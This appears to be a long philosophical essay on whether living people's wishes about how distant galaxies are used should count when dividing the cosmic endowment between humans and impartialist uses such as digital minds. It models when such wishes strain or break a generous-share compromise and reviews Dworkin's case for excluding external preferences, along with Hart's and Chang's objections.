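# External preferences of living people about how the rest of the cosmos is used

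## The proposal to give everyone alive a generous share, and the preferences it leaves out

An external preference is a preference about what other people get or do, rather than about what one gets or does oneself. Most writing about such preferences concerns ordinary politics, where one citizen may want another to worship differently or to receive less. Advanced AI may allow a civilisation from Earth to settle other galaxies, and philosophers have begun to ask how people should divide what lies there. External preferences matter to this question too. One answer, the generous-share compromise, is to give everyone alive a share that satisfies nearly all their wants for themselves and leave almost all of the cosmos for other purposes. The cosmos looks easily large enough for this, but many people also have wishes about the part they would not own, and advocates of the compromise have written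 little about those wishes.

### What there is to divide

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of space is speeding up, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that the region humanity can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and holds about 20 billion galaxies, which contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These galaxies are less than 5% of those astronomers can now observe.

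These figures are upper bounds. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as spacecraft travelling at light speed. About 98% of all matter is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, which may be impossible to use. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use a lower estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. The difference hardly matters for the argument about shares, since even 10¹⁸ stars would be more than a hundred million for each person now alive.

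### Why an impartialist wants nearly all of it

An impartialist holds that well-being counts equally whoever has it and wherever it occurs, and so wants people to use the cosmos to produce as much of it as possible. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, are the standard example. To an impartialist, a galaxy billions of light years away is worth as much as the Milky Way if it can support as many equally good lives. Doubling the resources doubles the value, so the impartialist always wants more of them.

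The lives in question would probably be those of digital minds rather than humans. A digital mind runs on a computer and may have experiences and interests, though whether a computer can have experiences is an open question. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that a suitably built one can, and describe how such a mind could draw far more well-being than a human from the same resources. It would need no housing or medicine, and its makers could copy it as easily as any other software. On fast hardware, it might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

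Its makers could also give it a better balance of pleasure and pain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution favored more intense pain than pleasure in humans, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy that asymmetry. Even without any gain in happiness per life, the number of possible lives supports the same conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the endowment could support roughly 10³⁵ biological human lives, or 10⁵⁸ or more digital ones.

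Hedonium is the extreme case. It is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, whether or not a human observer would recognise anything in it as a life. Only some impartialists want it. Those who think well-being consists partly of knowledge or friendship would build something else, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could surpass humans in those goods too. Hedonium is also of interest to people who are not utilitarians. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay about things many people want to exist for moral reasons, lists it alongside civilisations of flourishing people as something everyone in a future society might value.

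### Three policies

Followed strictly, the impartialist's reasoning ends badly for humans. Once these highly efficient minds exist, Shulman and Bostrom observe, a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to them and let humanity perish when it had stopped being useful. Looking for something that both sides could accept, they compare three policies:

- Policy A gives all resources to humans.
- Policy B gives all resources to digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being.
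- Policy C gives 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans.

For a total utilitarian, value is proportional to resources, so policy C is about 99.99% as good as policy B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for an ordinary human, policy C may be "90+%" as desirable as policy A. They conclude that it is worth giving up some chance of A and some chance of B for a better chance of C. Someone might favour this trade as a hedge against being wrong about ethics, out of respect for the variety of moral views, or to avoid conflict.

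The second estimate needs more support than the first. On Ord's count, 0.01% of the endowment is two million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people alive. An equal division would give each person between 12 million and 1.2 billion stars. Under policy A, each person would have ten thousand times as much, or two to three galaxies. The estimate therefore depends on the claim that this difference matters little to each person. The only reason Shulman and Bostrom give for that claim is the "astronomical wealth" that digital minds would make possible.

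The proposal relies on the claim that most wants for oneself are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. With food, comfort and good health, for example, the first improvements matter a great deal and later ones matter less and less.

Shulman and Bostrom do not derive the 90% figure, but a rough check supports it as a reasonable estimate of how people would value their own share. Suppose that each tenfold increase in a person's resources adds the same amount to their satisfaction, as economists often assume. Ord puts the power that humanity now controls at about 12 trillion watts and the starlight of the whole affectable region at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Going from the first figure to the second takes about 33.5 tenfold increases, and policy C gives up only the last four. If the population stayed constant and everyone had an equal share, each person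 would get about 88% of the gain in satisfaction that policy A offers, or more if satisfaction levels off faster than assumed.

Shulman and Bostrom speak of a portion for humans in general. In the earlier paper, Bostrom and colleagues argue for including every living person because developing very powerful AI exposes everyone to risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the danger, so fairness requires that she also share the benefit. They add a general principle, "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. Under this principle, a very rich future should fulfil a wide range of satiable values wherever a minute fraction of its resources would be enough. In their example, which is modest by cosmic standards, an economy 50 to 75 times as large as that of 2017 could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year out of 5% of its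 output.

A newer version, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), gives people with common-sense values the Milky Way to turn into the utopia they want, and gives total utilitarians all the other accessible galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. One galaxy in 20 billion is far less than 0.01%, but by Ord's figures it still provides the light of about a dozen suns for each person alive. Forethought calls two sets of values "resource-compatible" if the same total resources can satisfy both almost fully at once. The compromise amounts to a claim that ordinary human wants and impartialist values are resource-compatible.

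A generous share would not satisfy everything people might want for themselves. Forethought points out that a person could coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or wish to have more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. The LessWrong forum post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that mansions quickly lose their appeal as they grow, but the number of years a person could live rises almost in proportion to the resources they control. For someone who values every additional year equally and without limit, policy C would be worth 0.01% as much as policy A. It is unknown how many people would want that on reflection, and both lifespans would be longer than anyone can now picture. Still, this dispute is about how large a share must be to count as generous, and a larger share would not help someone who objects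 to what happens in other people's shares.

### Wishes about everything else

In general, a person's satisfaction depends on their own share and on how others use everything else. Shulman and Bostrom's case for policy C rests on the person's own share. Satisfaction levels off as that share grows, so the person loses little by giving up the remaining 99.99%. This is correct if the person doesn't care how others use the rest, or happens to like what they do with it.

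A simple formula shows what changes if neither is true. Let

U = (1 − k) · s(x) + k · e(w)

where s measures how far the person's wants for themselves are met, e measures how far their wishes about the rest are met, both run from 0 to 1, and k is the weight they put on the rest. Take someone for whom the compromise achieves s = 0.95. If k is zero, U is 0.95 and the compromise has done what it promised. If k is 0.4 and the person considers the actual use of the rest as bad as any could be, e is zero and U falls to 0.57. Extra galaxies for that person are almost no help, since even a perfect score on their own share would raise U only to 0.6. (The formula is generous to the compromise in one respect, because it assumes that people are willing to weigh the two things against each other at all.)

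The difficulty would also arise under policy A, where digital minds would not receive the larger part. Each person would still own only a tiny fraction of the total, and some of their neighbours would be impartialists, free to fill their own galaxies with hedonium.

There is some reason to doubt that k is conveniently close to zero for nearly everyone when it comes to the resources that the compromise gives away. Forethought notes, in its essay on moral public goods, that people may one day decide how to use galaxies they will never visit, and that most of what they could gain from such decisions is moral or ideological. If so, people would lose little personally by giving up distant galaxies as property, but most of their external preferences would be about how those same galaxies are used.

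Bostrom and colleagues limit their principle to satiable values that meet "no direct opposition" and that compete with more popular values only because resources are scarce. Wealth removes scarcity, but people may still object to the very thing that the other side wants to build. Shulman and Bostrom also allow one restriction on the use of the larger part. They think a consensus policy should include measures against the highly efficient production of misery, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off. That restriction is easy to agree on, since total utilitarians want it as much as anyone. Other wishes about the larger part conflict directly with what its owners would want to do with it.

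The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one gets or does oneself, from external preferences, which are about what others get or do. He argued that a government adding up its citizens' wants should leave out the external ones, because counting them gives some people's wants extra weight. In the case of space, external preferences include any preference about resources that others control. Some of these are also impersonal, meaning that they concern the state of the world and not anyone's share, such as a wish for wilderness to exist.

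The first of three recurring examples is a person who objects to hedonium. They have all they want for themselves, but they think a galaxy of pure pleasure, without thought, history or company, would be a waste or something worse. They don't mind the impartialist owning distant space and object only to this use of it.

The second person wants space to stay human or wild. This person may want people recognisably like us to live among the stars, and may also want most of the stars left as they are, and these wishes can conflict. Forethought expects that some groups will want to preserve particularly beautiful areas of the cosmos, which is a mild form of the wish to keep space wild. A stronger form would cover nearly everything that the compromise assigns to the impartialist.

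The third person wants no digital minds to exist, but Policy C gives such minds 99.99% of everything. This person has a veto preference, meaning an external preference that is met only if a certain use occurs nowhere. Shulman and Bostrom report a similar view from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2010 that humans have reason to oppose the creation of "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or capacity for well-being. One form of the worry is that such beings would have the stronger claim to scarce resources and humans would lose out. A share that humans could be certain of keeping would go a long way towards answering that worry, but it would not answer someone who thinks that making such minds is wrong in itself.

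Impartialists have as much at stake here as the people who object to their plans. Forethought warns that if a majority decides, it could ban things that it does not especially value but that a minority values highly. A ban on digital minds throughout the cosmos would have very little effect on the majority's own lives, but it could deprive a total utilitarian of almost everything that policy C was meant to secure. Ignoring such wishes, however, may leave many people with a future that they regard as mostly wasted or mostly wrong, however rich they are in it. Should living people's wishes about the part of the cosmos they would not own count when someone decides how to use it? If so, can the generous-share compromise still give each side nearly all of what it wants?

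## Which preferences about other people's resources are cheap to satisfy

Honouring some of living people's wishes about the rest of the cosmos would take less than a billionth of the cosmic endowment away from an impartialist, while honouring others would take nearly all of it. It helps to know how much a wish would take before asking whether it should count.

Suppose the impartialist scores 1 if people put the whole endowment to its best use and 0 if nothing of value comes of it. Losing 1% of the endowment then lowers their score by 0.01. Someone with an external preference scores 1 if they get all they want for themselves and their wishes about the rest are also met. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the essay series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, bases such scores on gambles, so that a future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best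 feasible future and extinction. MacAskill calls a future "mostly-great" if it scores above 0.5 and "near-best" if it scores above 0.9.

The same thresholds can define two ways external preferences affect the generous-share compromise. The compromise *strains* if it leaves either side noticeably worse off than promised, but some division still leaves both above 0.5. It *breaks* if no division leaves both above 0.5, which means at least one side would rather toss a coin for everything than accept any division on offer. A division here includes any rules about what owners may do with their shares.

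Now suppose that a person puts weight w on a single wish about the rest and 1 − w on their own share, which is worth 0.9 to them under the compromise. In the earlier formula, this is the case where one wish accounts for all of k. The person scores 0.9(1 − w) + w if others honour the wish and 0.9(1 − w) if they ignore it completely, so ignoring it costs them w, whatever the wish is about. What varies is how much the impartialist loses by honouring the wish, and whether honouring it in part does any good. On both points, five kinds of wish come apart:

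- A person may want a particular place kept a certain way, such as Mars wild.
- They may want a fixed fraction of space kept that way, wherever it lies.
- They may want as much of space as possible kept that way.
- They may want a certain use to occur nowhere, which is a veto preference.
- They may care how others use space, but less and less with distance.

### Particular places and fixed fractions

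The impartialist can satisfy wishes about a particular place by giving up almost no resources. Keeping Mars wild sets aside part of the system around one of at least 10²¹ stars, and reserving the entire Milky Way sets aside one galaxy in 20 billion. A place can also stay wild and still allow visitors. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, describe a proposal for parks on Mars where visitors could land in set areas and follow set routes, provided they left no waste and sterilised the outside of their suits and vehicles.

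If a fixed fraction of all galaxies is reserved, the impartialist loses the same fraction of the achievable value. A reserve under 10% still leaves the impartialist with a near-best future, and one between 10% and 50% makes the compromise harder to maintain but still workable.

Small reserves may be enough for many people. MacAskill distinguishes linear value functions, on which twice the resources bring twice the value, from bounded ones, which level off near a maximum. Suppose someone's wish for wilderness is bounded, and reserving a fraction p of the resources gives them p/(p + 0.001) of the most satisfaction the wish could bring. A 1% reserve gives them 91% of it, and a 10% reserve gives them 99%.

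Elvis and Milligan defend a much larger fraction. Under their "one-eighth principle", people would use at most an eighth of the exploitable materials of the Solar System and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose this limit to leave time to change course. If an economy's use of fresh materials grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles every 20 years, so the economy would go from using an eighth of these materials to using all of them in 60 years. Elvis and Milligan argue that the limit is less restrictive than it sounds, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated ore reserves, and the economy would take about 400 years to reach the limit.

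Within the Solar System, the principle would deprive the impartialist of almost nothing. If people applied the same fraction to the whole cosmic endowment, which Elvis and Milligan do not propose, the impartialist would lose seven-eighths of it. The remaining eighth would be ample for anyone whose wants level off, but an impartialist would keep wanting more. The argument from growth is also weaker at that scale, because Elvis and Milligan would let the principle lapse if growth stopped being exponential, and settlers limited by the speed of light cannot keep doubling their resources for long.

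How easily a preference about a fraction of the cosmos can be satisfied also depends on what the total includes. Most matter may be impossible to use anyway, so someone who simply wants most matter left alone could probably have their way without anyone else giving anything up. Similarly, if someone counts the visible galaxies that Ord places beyond human reach, most of the universe is already untouched by humans. Elvis and Milligan's principle is harder to satisfy because it counts only materials that people could exploit, which excludes the Sun, for example, and possibly Jupiter.

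### As much as possible

Some people would not be satisfied with only a fraction of the cosmos. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews proposals for leaving extraterrestrial sites "maximally intact", ideally free of any influence from Earth, including robots. Those proposals concern the Solar System, but MacAskill writes that on some environmentalist views, and on some views that focus on preventing suffering, the only good outcome might be one where most of the accessible cosmos remains a nature preserve for ever.

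If a person values wilderness linearly, every galaxy they gain is one the impartialist loses. With a reserve of fraction p, the impartialist scores 1 − p and the wilderness lover scores 0.9(1 − w) + wp. Someone with w = 0.6 scores 0.36 without a reserve and needs one of just over 23% to score above 0.5. With w = 0.8, the reserve has to exceed 40%. For any w below 1, some reserve smaller than half keeps both sides above 0.5, so compromise is still possible, but the impartialist may have to give up almost half of the galaxies. MacAskill generally expects little gain from compromise between two linear views unless a single use of resources serves both.

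All this assumes that people who want wilderness preserved would be partly satisfied if part of it were reserved. If one robotic visit to one distant moon would spoil the wilderness for someone, their preference can be satisfied only by leaving all of it untouched.

### Wishes that fade with distance

*Stratified Utopia* outlines a future in which the cosmos is divided into shells around Earth. Nearby resources would be used to satisfy ordinary values, and distant ones to satisfy more exotic values. The essay describes this as a "happy coincidence" because each kind of value mostly calls for resources the other can spare.

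Preferences that weaken with distance are easier to satisfy because most of a sphere's volume lies far from its centre. If galaxies are spread evenly through the region Ord describes, which has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, seven-eighths of them are more than halfway out from the centre. If the 0.01% of resources that humans receive under policy C consisted of the nearest galaxies, it would extend to about 770 million light years from Earth. If someone's concern about a galaxy halves with every 70 million light years of distance, about 98% of their total concern falls within that human region. They would still have to reach agreement with other humans, but the impartialist would give up nothing beyond the original 0.01%.

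A preference about nearby galaxies takes few resources to satisfy only if the person's concern fades quickly with distance. The number of galaxies at a given distance grows with the square of that distance. If concern falls only with the inverse square, a shell of galaxies near the edge matters as much as an equally thick shell close to home. The human region then covers less than 5% of the person's concern, and covering half of that concern would take an eighth of the endowment. Slower spacecraft would also increase the share of resources required. If they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, the human region, with its radius of 770 million light years, would contain 10% of all the matter people could reach.

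Concern that fades with time has a similar effect. Nothing from Earth can travel more than a million light years in the next million years, so someone who cares only about that period is concerned, at most, with the Milky Way and its small companion galaxies.

### Vetoes

Partial compliance does nothing for someone whose preference is a veto, such as a person who wants no digital minds to exist, even if impartialists reduce those minds from 99.99% of the cosmos to 1%, or to a single galaxy.

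Honouring this veto on digital minds in full would leave the impartialist with almost nothing. If value depends on the number of lives, the estimates by Bostrom and colleagues imply that a cosmos without digital minds would keep at most one part in 10²³ of its value. Less extreme figures lead to the same conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. In that case, a ban would cut the years of life that the same energy could support by a factor of 120, leaving less than 1%.

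For the holder, the value of the 99.99/0.01 division depends on w:

| Weight w on the veto | Holder's score if others ignore it | Holder's score if others honour it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

If w is below 4/9 (about 0.44), the holder scores more than 0.5 even when others ignore the veto, so the compromise is strained but holds. If w is above 4/9, ignoring the veto leaves the holder below 0.5, and honouring it leaves the impartialist near zero. No intermediate option helps, so the compromise fails.

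The right-hand column probably overstates how good a ban would be for the holder. The holder's 0.9 relies on wealth that digital minds would create, and humans might be much poorer without them. If the holder's own share were worth only 0.6 in a cosmos without digital minds, the holder would be better off without the ban unless w exceeded about 0.23. If machines could do the same work without experiencing anything, a ban would not cause this loss.

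Impartialists may lose far less from a veto on hedonium. The only impartialist who would build it is a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, and the hedonist's loss depends on the best substitute that the objector would tolerate. The loss could be heavy, because MacAskill argues that the best uses of resources probably yield far more value per unit than almost any others. But the hedonist would choose the best of the permitted uses, which might come close to hedonium. MacAskill suggests that hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree on a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If those beings got 80% as much pleasure as hedonium from the same resources, and the objector accepted them, the hedonist would lose 0.2. If they got 40% as much, the hedonist would lose 0.6, and the compromise would fail if the objector's w was above 0.44.

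Some preferences are in effect vetoes, even though the people who hold them care about amounts. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers views that total good and bad things separately and cap each total. Suppose x star systems full of good things have a value of x/(1 + x), and x star systems full of bad things have a value of −x/(1 + x). A cosmos of 10²² good star systems scores almost 1, but adding one star system full of bad things lowers the score to 0.5. Someone who counted digital minds as bad in this way would be barely better off if impartialists gave up 99% of them. To raise that person's score to 0.9, impartialists would have to confine digital minds to about a ninth of one star system.

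A veto also has to hold everywhere. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that even very unlikely violations become almost certain across billions of galaxies. With 10²² star systems, a 90% chance of no violation requires the risk in each system to stay below about one in 10²³. To prevent the gravest dangers, such as weapons that could destroy the universe, the paper proposes putting a superintelligent guardian on every outgoing probe. The guardian would audit how colonists use their computers and always be strong enough to stop them. People could add new prohibitions by vote, so in principle the same system could enforce a ban on digital minds.

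However, Forethought wants to limit enforcement to harms on a galactic scale, and accepts that such surveillance would make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-determination. It also suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once galaxies are too far apart to affect one another, which Ord expects in about 150 billion years. That shutdown would not satisfy someone who wants no digital minds ever to exist. If the chance of perfect compliance is q, a ban gives the holder an average gain of only wq, while the impartialist is certain to lose nearly everything.

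### Many wishes at once

With billions of people rather than one, the share of resources needed to satisfy everyone depends heavily on how their wishes combine. If a million people each want 1% of galaxies left wild and don't mind which ones, a single reserve of 1% satisfies them all. If each insists on a particular 1%, the reserves add up. Ten reserves chosen at random would cover almost 10% of the endowment, and seventy would cover more than half. Wishes about single places can add up too. If everyone alive named a different galaxy, they would take 40% of the endowment, but if everyone named a different star, they would take less than one part in 100 billion.

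People may also want the same place for different purposes. MacAskill gives the example of two people who both think worship is important but believe in different gods. They have less to gain from a deal with each other than either has from a deal with an environmentalist, because no single act serves both gods. Similarly, a group that wants Mars kept wild and a group that wants it settled could each reach a deal with an impartialist who has no interest in Mars, but offering either group distant galaxies wouldn't resolve their dispute with each other.

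Losses from vetoes tend to compound. MacAskill models the value of the future as a product of several factors, so one low factor lowers the whole. Vetoes could combine in the same way. If each one leaves the impartialist with 80% of what was attainable before, three leave 51% and four leave 41%. Any one of the four would only have strained the compromise, but honouring all of them takes away more than half of what the impartialist could have attained.

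Two vetoes can also contradict each other. Suppose one person wants nobody to use any star beyond the Sun, and another thinks it an intolerable waste to leave any usable star idle. Every usable star beyond the Sun must be either used or left idle, so no division satisfies both people. If each values their own share at 0.9 and puts a weight of more than 0.44 on their veto, at least one of them scores below 0.5 however the stars are used. This conflict doesn't involve impartialists, and it would arise just as easily under policy A, where humans own everything.

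## The case for leaving external preferences out: Dworkin's argument and its critics

The sacrifice needed to honour a wish about distant space matters only if the wish deserves some weight. Dworkin gave the best-known argument that external preferences deserve no weight when officials justify a policy by adding up what people want. He published it in 1976 in The New York Review of Books, in an essay about racial preferences in law school admissions, and again the next year as a chapter of *Taking Rights Seriously*. Critics attacked the argument and Dworkin restated it, leaving several versions that differ in what they imply about hedonium, wild galaxies and digital minds.

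### Why counting them looked unequal

In 1945 the University of Texas Law School turned away a black applicant named Sweatt because state law reserved the school for whites. Preference utilitarianism, a common view, holds that a policy makes a community better off if it satisfies more preferences overall, weighted by their strength. Dworkin thought it plausible that most Texans wanted segregation, and that their preferences outweighed the opposing ones even when weighted this way. He wanted to explain why this could not justify excluding Sweatt.

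His explanation starts with why adding up preferences is attractive. If a community has too little medicine, the method favours treating the sickest first. If it can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both, the larger group of users gets its way, unless the smaller group wants its building much more. Nobody wins because officials or neighbours think them worthier than the rest. The method therefore seems to respect what Dworkin calls the right to treatment as an equal, a right to have one's interests weighed as fully and sympathetically as anyone else's. This is different from a right to an equal share. If a parent has one dose of a drug and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable, tossing a coin for the dose would not show equal concern.

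A white applicant may want segregation because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference. He may also want it because he has contempt for black people, which is an external preference. If officials count the contempt, Sweatt's chances depend on what others think of him as well as on how many others want the same places and how badly. The same thing happens if officials count the preferences of healthy racists who want scarce medicine to go to a white patient when a black patient needs it more. Dworkin concluded that counting external preferences does not treat the losers as equals, and that officials should count only personal ones.

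Friendly preferences distort the sum too. Suppose a town of 100 people chooses between the pool and the theatre, and everyone cares equally strongly. If 35 people would use the pool and 45 would use the theatre, personal preferences favour the theatre. The other 20 would use neither, but they admire athletes and vote for the pool, which wins by 55 to 45. In effect, each swimmer's wish counts as about 1.6 votes. Dworkin called this "a form of double counting", because a swimmer benefits from his own preference and also from that of someone who is pleased to see him swim. The pool would also win if the 20 voted for it because they thought the theatre immoral.

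Dworkin later gave a starker case. If an overcrowded lifeboat will sink unless one passenger goes overboard, it would be unfair to hold a vote and drown the least popular person, and fairer to draw lots. All the passengers want to live, so in a vote their personal preferences would roughly cancel out, and their likes and dislikes of one another would decide who dies.

Michael Winger, a reader of the original essay, objected in a letter that arguments for charity and welfare programmes must also depend on external preferences. This is not quite right, because poor people have strong personal preferences for food and shelter, and those count. Dworkin's essay also allows a second reply, since it distinguishes utilitarian arguments from "ideal" ones, which hold that a policy makes society more just whatever its citizens want. Dworkin defended preferential admission for minority applicants on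 both grounds.

Dworkin excludes external preferences from the count of what people want, but he does not exclude the opinions behind them. Applied to space, this means that people who think wilderness is valuable could still try to persuade everyone else that it is, but could not argue that distant galaxies should stay wild because many people want them to.

### Personal, political and impersonal preferences

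Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, drew the lines more finely. He was examining the idea that a just society would make people equally successful in getting what they want, and he needed to know which wants such a society would count. Besides personal preferences, he described two other kinds:

- Political preferences are about how the community's goods, resources and opportunities should go to others. They include formal theories, for example that goods should go to those who merit them, and also a plain wish that people one likes should have more.
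- Impersonal preferences are about things other than anyone's life or situation. Dworkin's examples are the advance of science and the conservation of beauty that one will never see.

He admitted that the kinds may overlap and that some preferences may fit none of them.

The wish for wild galaxies fits the description of an impersonal preference almost exactly. It may concern resources that somebody else controls, but it is not about who deserves what. The 1976 essay defined external preferences as preferences about the assignment of goods and opportunities to others, so its argument does not clearly cover this wish. The related wish that people recognisably like us should live among the stars is closer to a political preference, because it is about who gets the room to live there.

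People who object to hedonium resemble the townspeople who think the theatre immoral. They object to what other owners do because they have a low opinion of those owners' ideas about how to use matter well. But someone could also object to hedonium without having any opinion of the people who want it, as one might object to an ugly building.

A veto on digital minds looks external, because it concerns what others may create and whether certain others will exist. The reason behind it matters. A person who thinks a digital mind counts for less than a human with the same experiences has a preference much like that of the racists in Dworkin's example who are not sick themselves. Another person might want the same veto because they fear the minds would suffer.

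Dworkin's scheme would also exclude the impartialists' preferences. Impartialists want billions of galaxies used for the well-being of others, which is a political preference, or filled with hedonium, which may be an impersonal one, rather than used for their own enjoyment. If officials counted only personal preferences, they would ignore both the impartialists' claim to 99.99% of the cosmic endowment and the objections to it. Impartialists could still make an ideal argument, that a future with more well-being is better whether or not anyone alive wants it, but their opponents could make an ideal argument too.

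### Hart's objection to double counting

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked Dworkin's argument in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's 1992 collection *Rights*). He pointed out that real double counting would mean giving two votes to a Brahmin and one to an Untouchable. Non-swimmers who vote for a pool still get only one vote each, so in the town above, 100 people cast 100 votes. If officials threw out the 20 votes of people with no personal stake, those people would count for nothing on the question. Hart called this "undercounting" and thought it just as bad as double counting.

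Hart was right that counting external preferences is not literally double counting, and Dworkin more or less gave up that claim. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, a long defence of excluding external preferences, quotes Dworkin's later explanation that the phrase "double counting" was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". Chang also finds the phrase question-begging, because counting an external preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided, on other grounds, that it should not count.

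Hart expected Dworkin to fall back on the claim that when a majority denies people a liberty because it despises their way of life, it treats them as inferior. Hart answered that this complaint is about the preference's hostility, and no longer about the fact that it concerns other people. He also argued that defeat need not express contempt. The message to the losers may only be "You and your supporters are too few", and they can go on arguing until they win. In England, supporters of legalising homosexual relations lost several times before Parliament changed the law in 1967. Hart thought that the votes of heterosexuals with nothing to gain may have tipped the balance, and he could not see how counting those votes had wronged anybody.

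The English case supports Hart less than it seems to. If officials had ignored external preferences on both sides, the personal preferences of the men concerned would have faced almost no opposition, and the men would not have needed anyone's help. It is harder to answer Hart's other point, that a majority may think a practice mistaken or sinful and forbid it out of concern for the people who want it, without treating them as inferior. Someone who would ban digital minds to spare them suffering does not treat those minds as inferior either.

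Hart argued instead that some liberties are too precious for a majority to override, whether it acts on external preferences or on personal ones such as its own security and prosperity. He also did not think inequality was the main wrong in a religious ban, since a tyrant who banned all worship would treat all believers alike but do a greater evil. Hart's argument would protect impartialists even from a majority that wanted their galaxies for itself. But they would have to show that the freedom to fill a galaxy with hedonium matters to a human life in the way that freedom of worship does, which looks difficult.

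### The restated argument: Sarah and the Nazi

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, later reprinted as *Do We Have a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin no longer relied on the claim that officials count anything twice. He imagined a constitution that counts the preferences of one citizen, Sarah, twice as much as everyone else's, which nobody would call treating people as equals. He then imagined a neutral constitution in a community where many people love Sarah and want her preferences to have double weight. If ten admirers each care a tenth as much about Sarah's getting something as Sarah does, adding in their preferences doubles the weight of hers. The neutral constitution then has the same effect as the first.

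A utilitarian could reply that officials who count the admirers' preferences do not endorse the theory that Sarah matters more, but only take account of the disappointment some people will feel if she gets less. Dworkin answered with the case of a Nazi who wants the preferences of Aryans to count for more than those of Jews. Utilitarians justify adding up preferences on the ground that nobody is more entitled than anyone else to have theirs satisfied. If that is true, the Nazi's theory is false, and officials have a reason to defeat it. Although they can stay neutral between a poet and someone who prefers a trivial game, because their theory of justice does not rank the two, they cannot stay neutral about the Nazi's preference, which contradicts the principle that justifies adding up preferences. In Dworkin's phrase, a political theory has to occupy "all the logical space that its content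 requires".

*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won in a utilitarian sum, it would win because acting on it satisfied the most preferences, not because Aryans deserve more. The utilitarian procedure would therefore undercut the Nazi's claim to be right. The article also warns that Dworkin's argument would create so many rights against other people's aims that the idea of a right might become trivial.

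Chang agrees that "contradiction" is too strong a word. Utilitarians can believe that a theory is false, argue against it in public, and still hold that the satisfaction of its believers counts. But this puts them in the awkward position of finding out what other people believe about justice and adjusting policy to fit. Some people would lose things they want for themselves so that others could see a mistaken theory put into practice.

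Even if Dworkin were right about the contradiction, his argument would exclude the wrong set of preferences. Chang observes that utilitarians who followed it strictly would have to ignore every preference that comes from a rival theory of justice, even one as egalitarian as John Rawls's. Yet they would still count plain favouritism towards one's own kind, which involves no theory. Sarah's admirers might have no views about justice and simply be fond of her. In the case of space, the argument would exclude the preference of someone with a moral theory about wilderness but not that of someone who just likes the thought of untouched stars, even though satisfying either preference would take the same galaxies away from an impartialist.

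### Mixed motives

The constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely objected that nobody can distinguish personal from external preferences in practice. Dworkin had conceded part of this from the start. A white student's wish to study only with white classmates is personal in form, since it concerns his own company, but it usually depends on contempt for black people. Dworkin called such preferences parasitic on external ones and said that officials should not count them either. In his essay on pornography he went further, arguing that better information would not solve the problem because the words people use for motives, including their own, are too coarse to separate distaste from moral disapproval.

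Dworkin treated this difficulty as a reason for rights. A legislature cannot sort the votes it receives into personal and external parts, but it can predict that external preferences are likely to decide the outcome on certain subjects, such as sex and religion, and a constitution can keep those subjects away from majorities. Where motives are mixed, he proposed a finer rule, under which the law should not seriously damage anyone if the only justification is a preference that probably depends on thinking them a bad kind of person. Dworkin thought this rule would forbid a ban on the private use of pornography but permit warnings at shop doors, limits on indecent advertising, and zoning of the shops, provided customers need travel no further than people do for stereo equipment or diamonds.

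This version is easier to use than the others because officials need to measure only the damage, which is often easier to see than the motive. A rule that kept hedonium out of the Milky Way would resemble zoning, since a hedonist would lose almost nothing. A ban on hedonium everywhere would be more like a ban on private use, though a good substitute could reduce the damage. A ban on digital minds would do an impartialist serious damage by any measure.

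Chang points out another problem, which zoning does not solve. Dworkin never defined the "goods" that a personal preference is about. If having one's external preferences satisfied is itself a good, then any external preference can be made personal by rewording it. "I want nobody to build hedonium" becomes "I want to live in a universe without hedonium." Chang suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps the person's own sensory or physical experiences. Under that definition, rewording does not make the preference personal when the hedonium is a billion light years away and the objector would never perceive any difference. The definition would also make every wish about distant space non-personal, however deeply felt.

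### Mill, Harsanyi and Goodin

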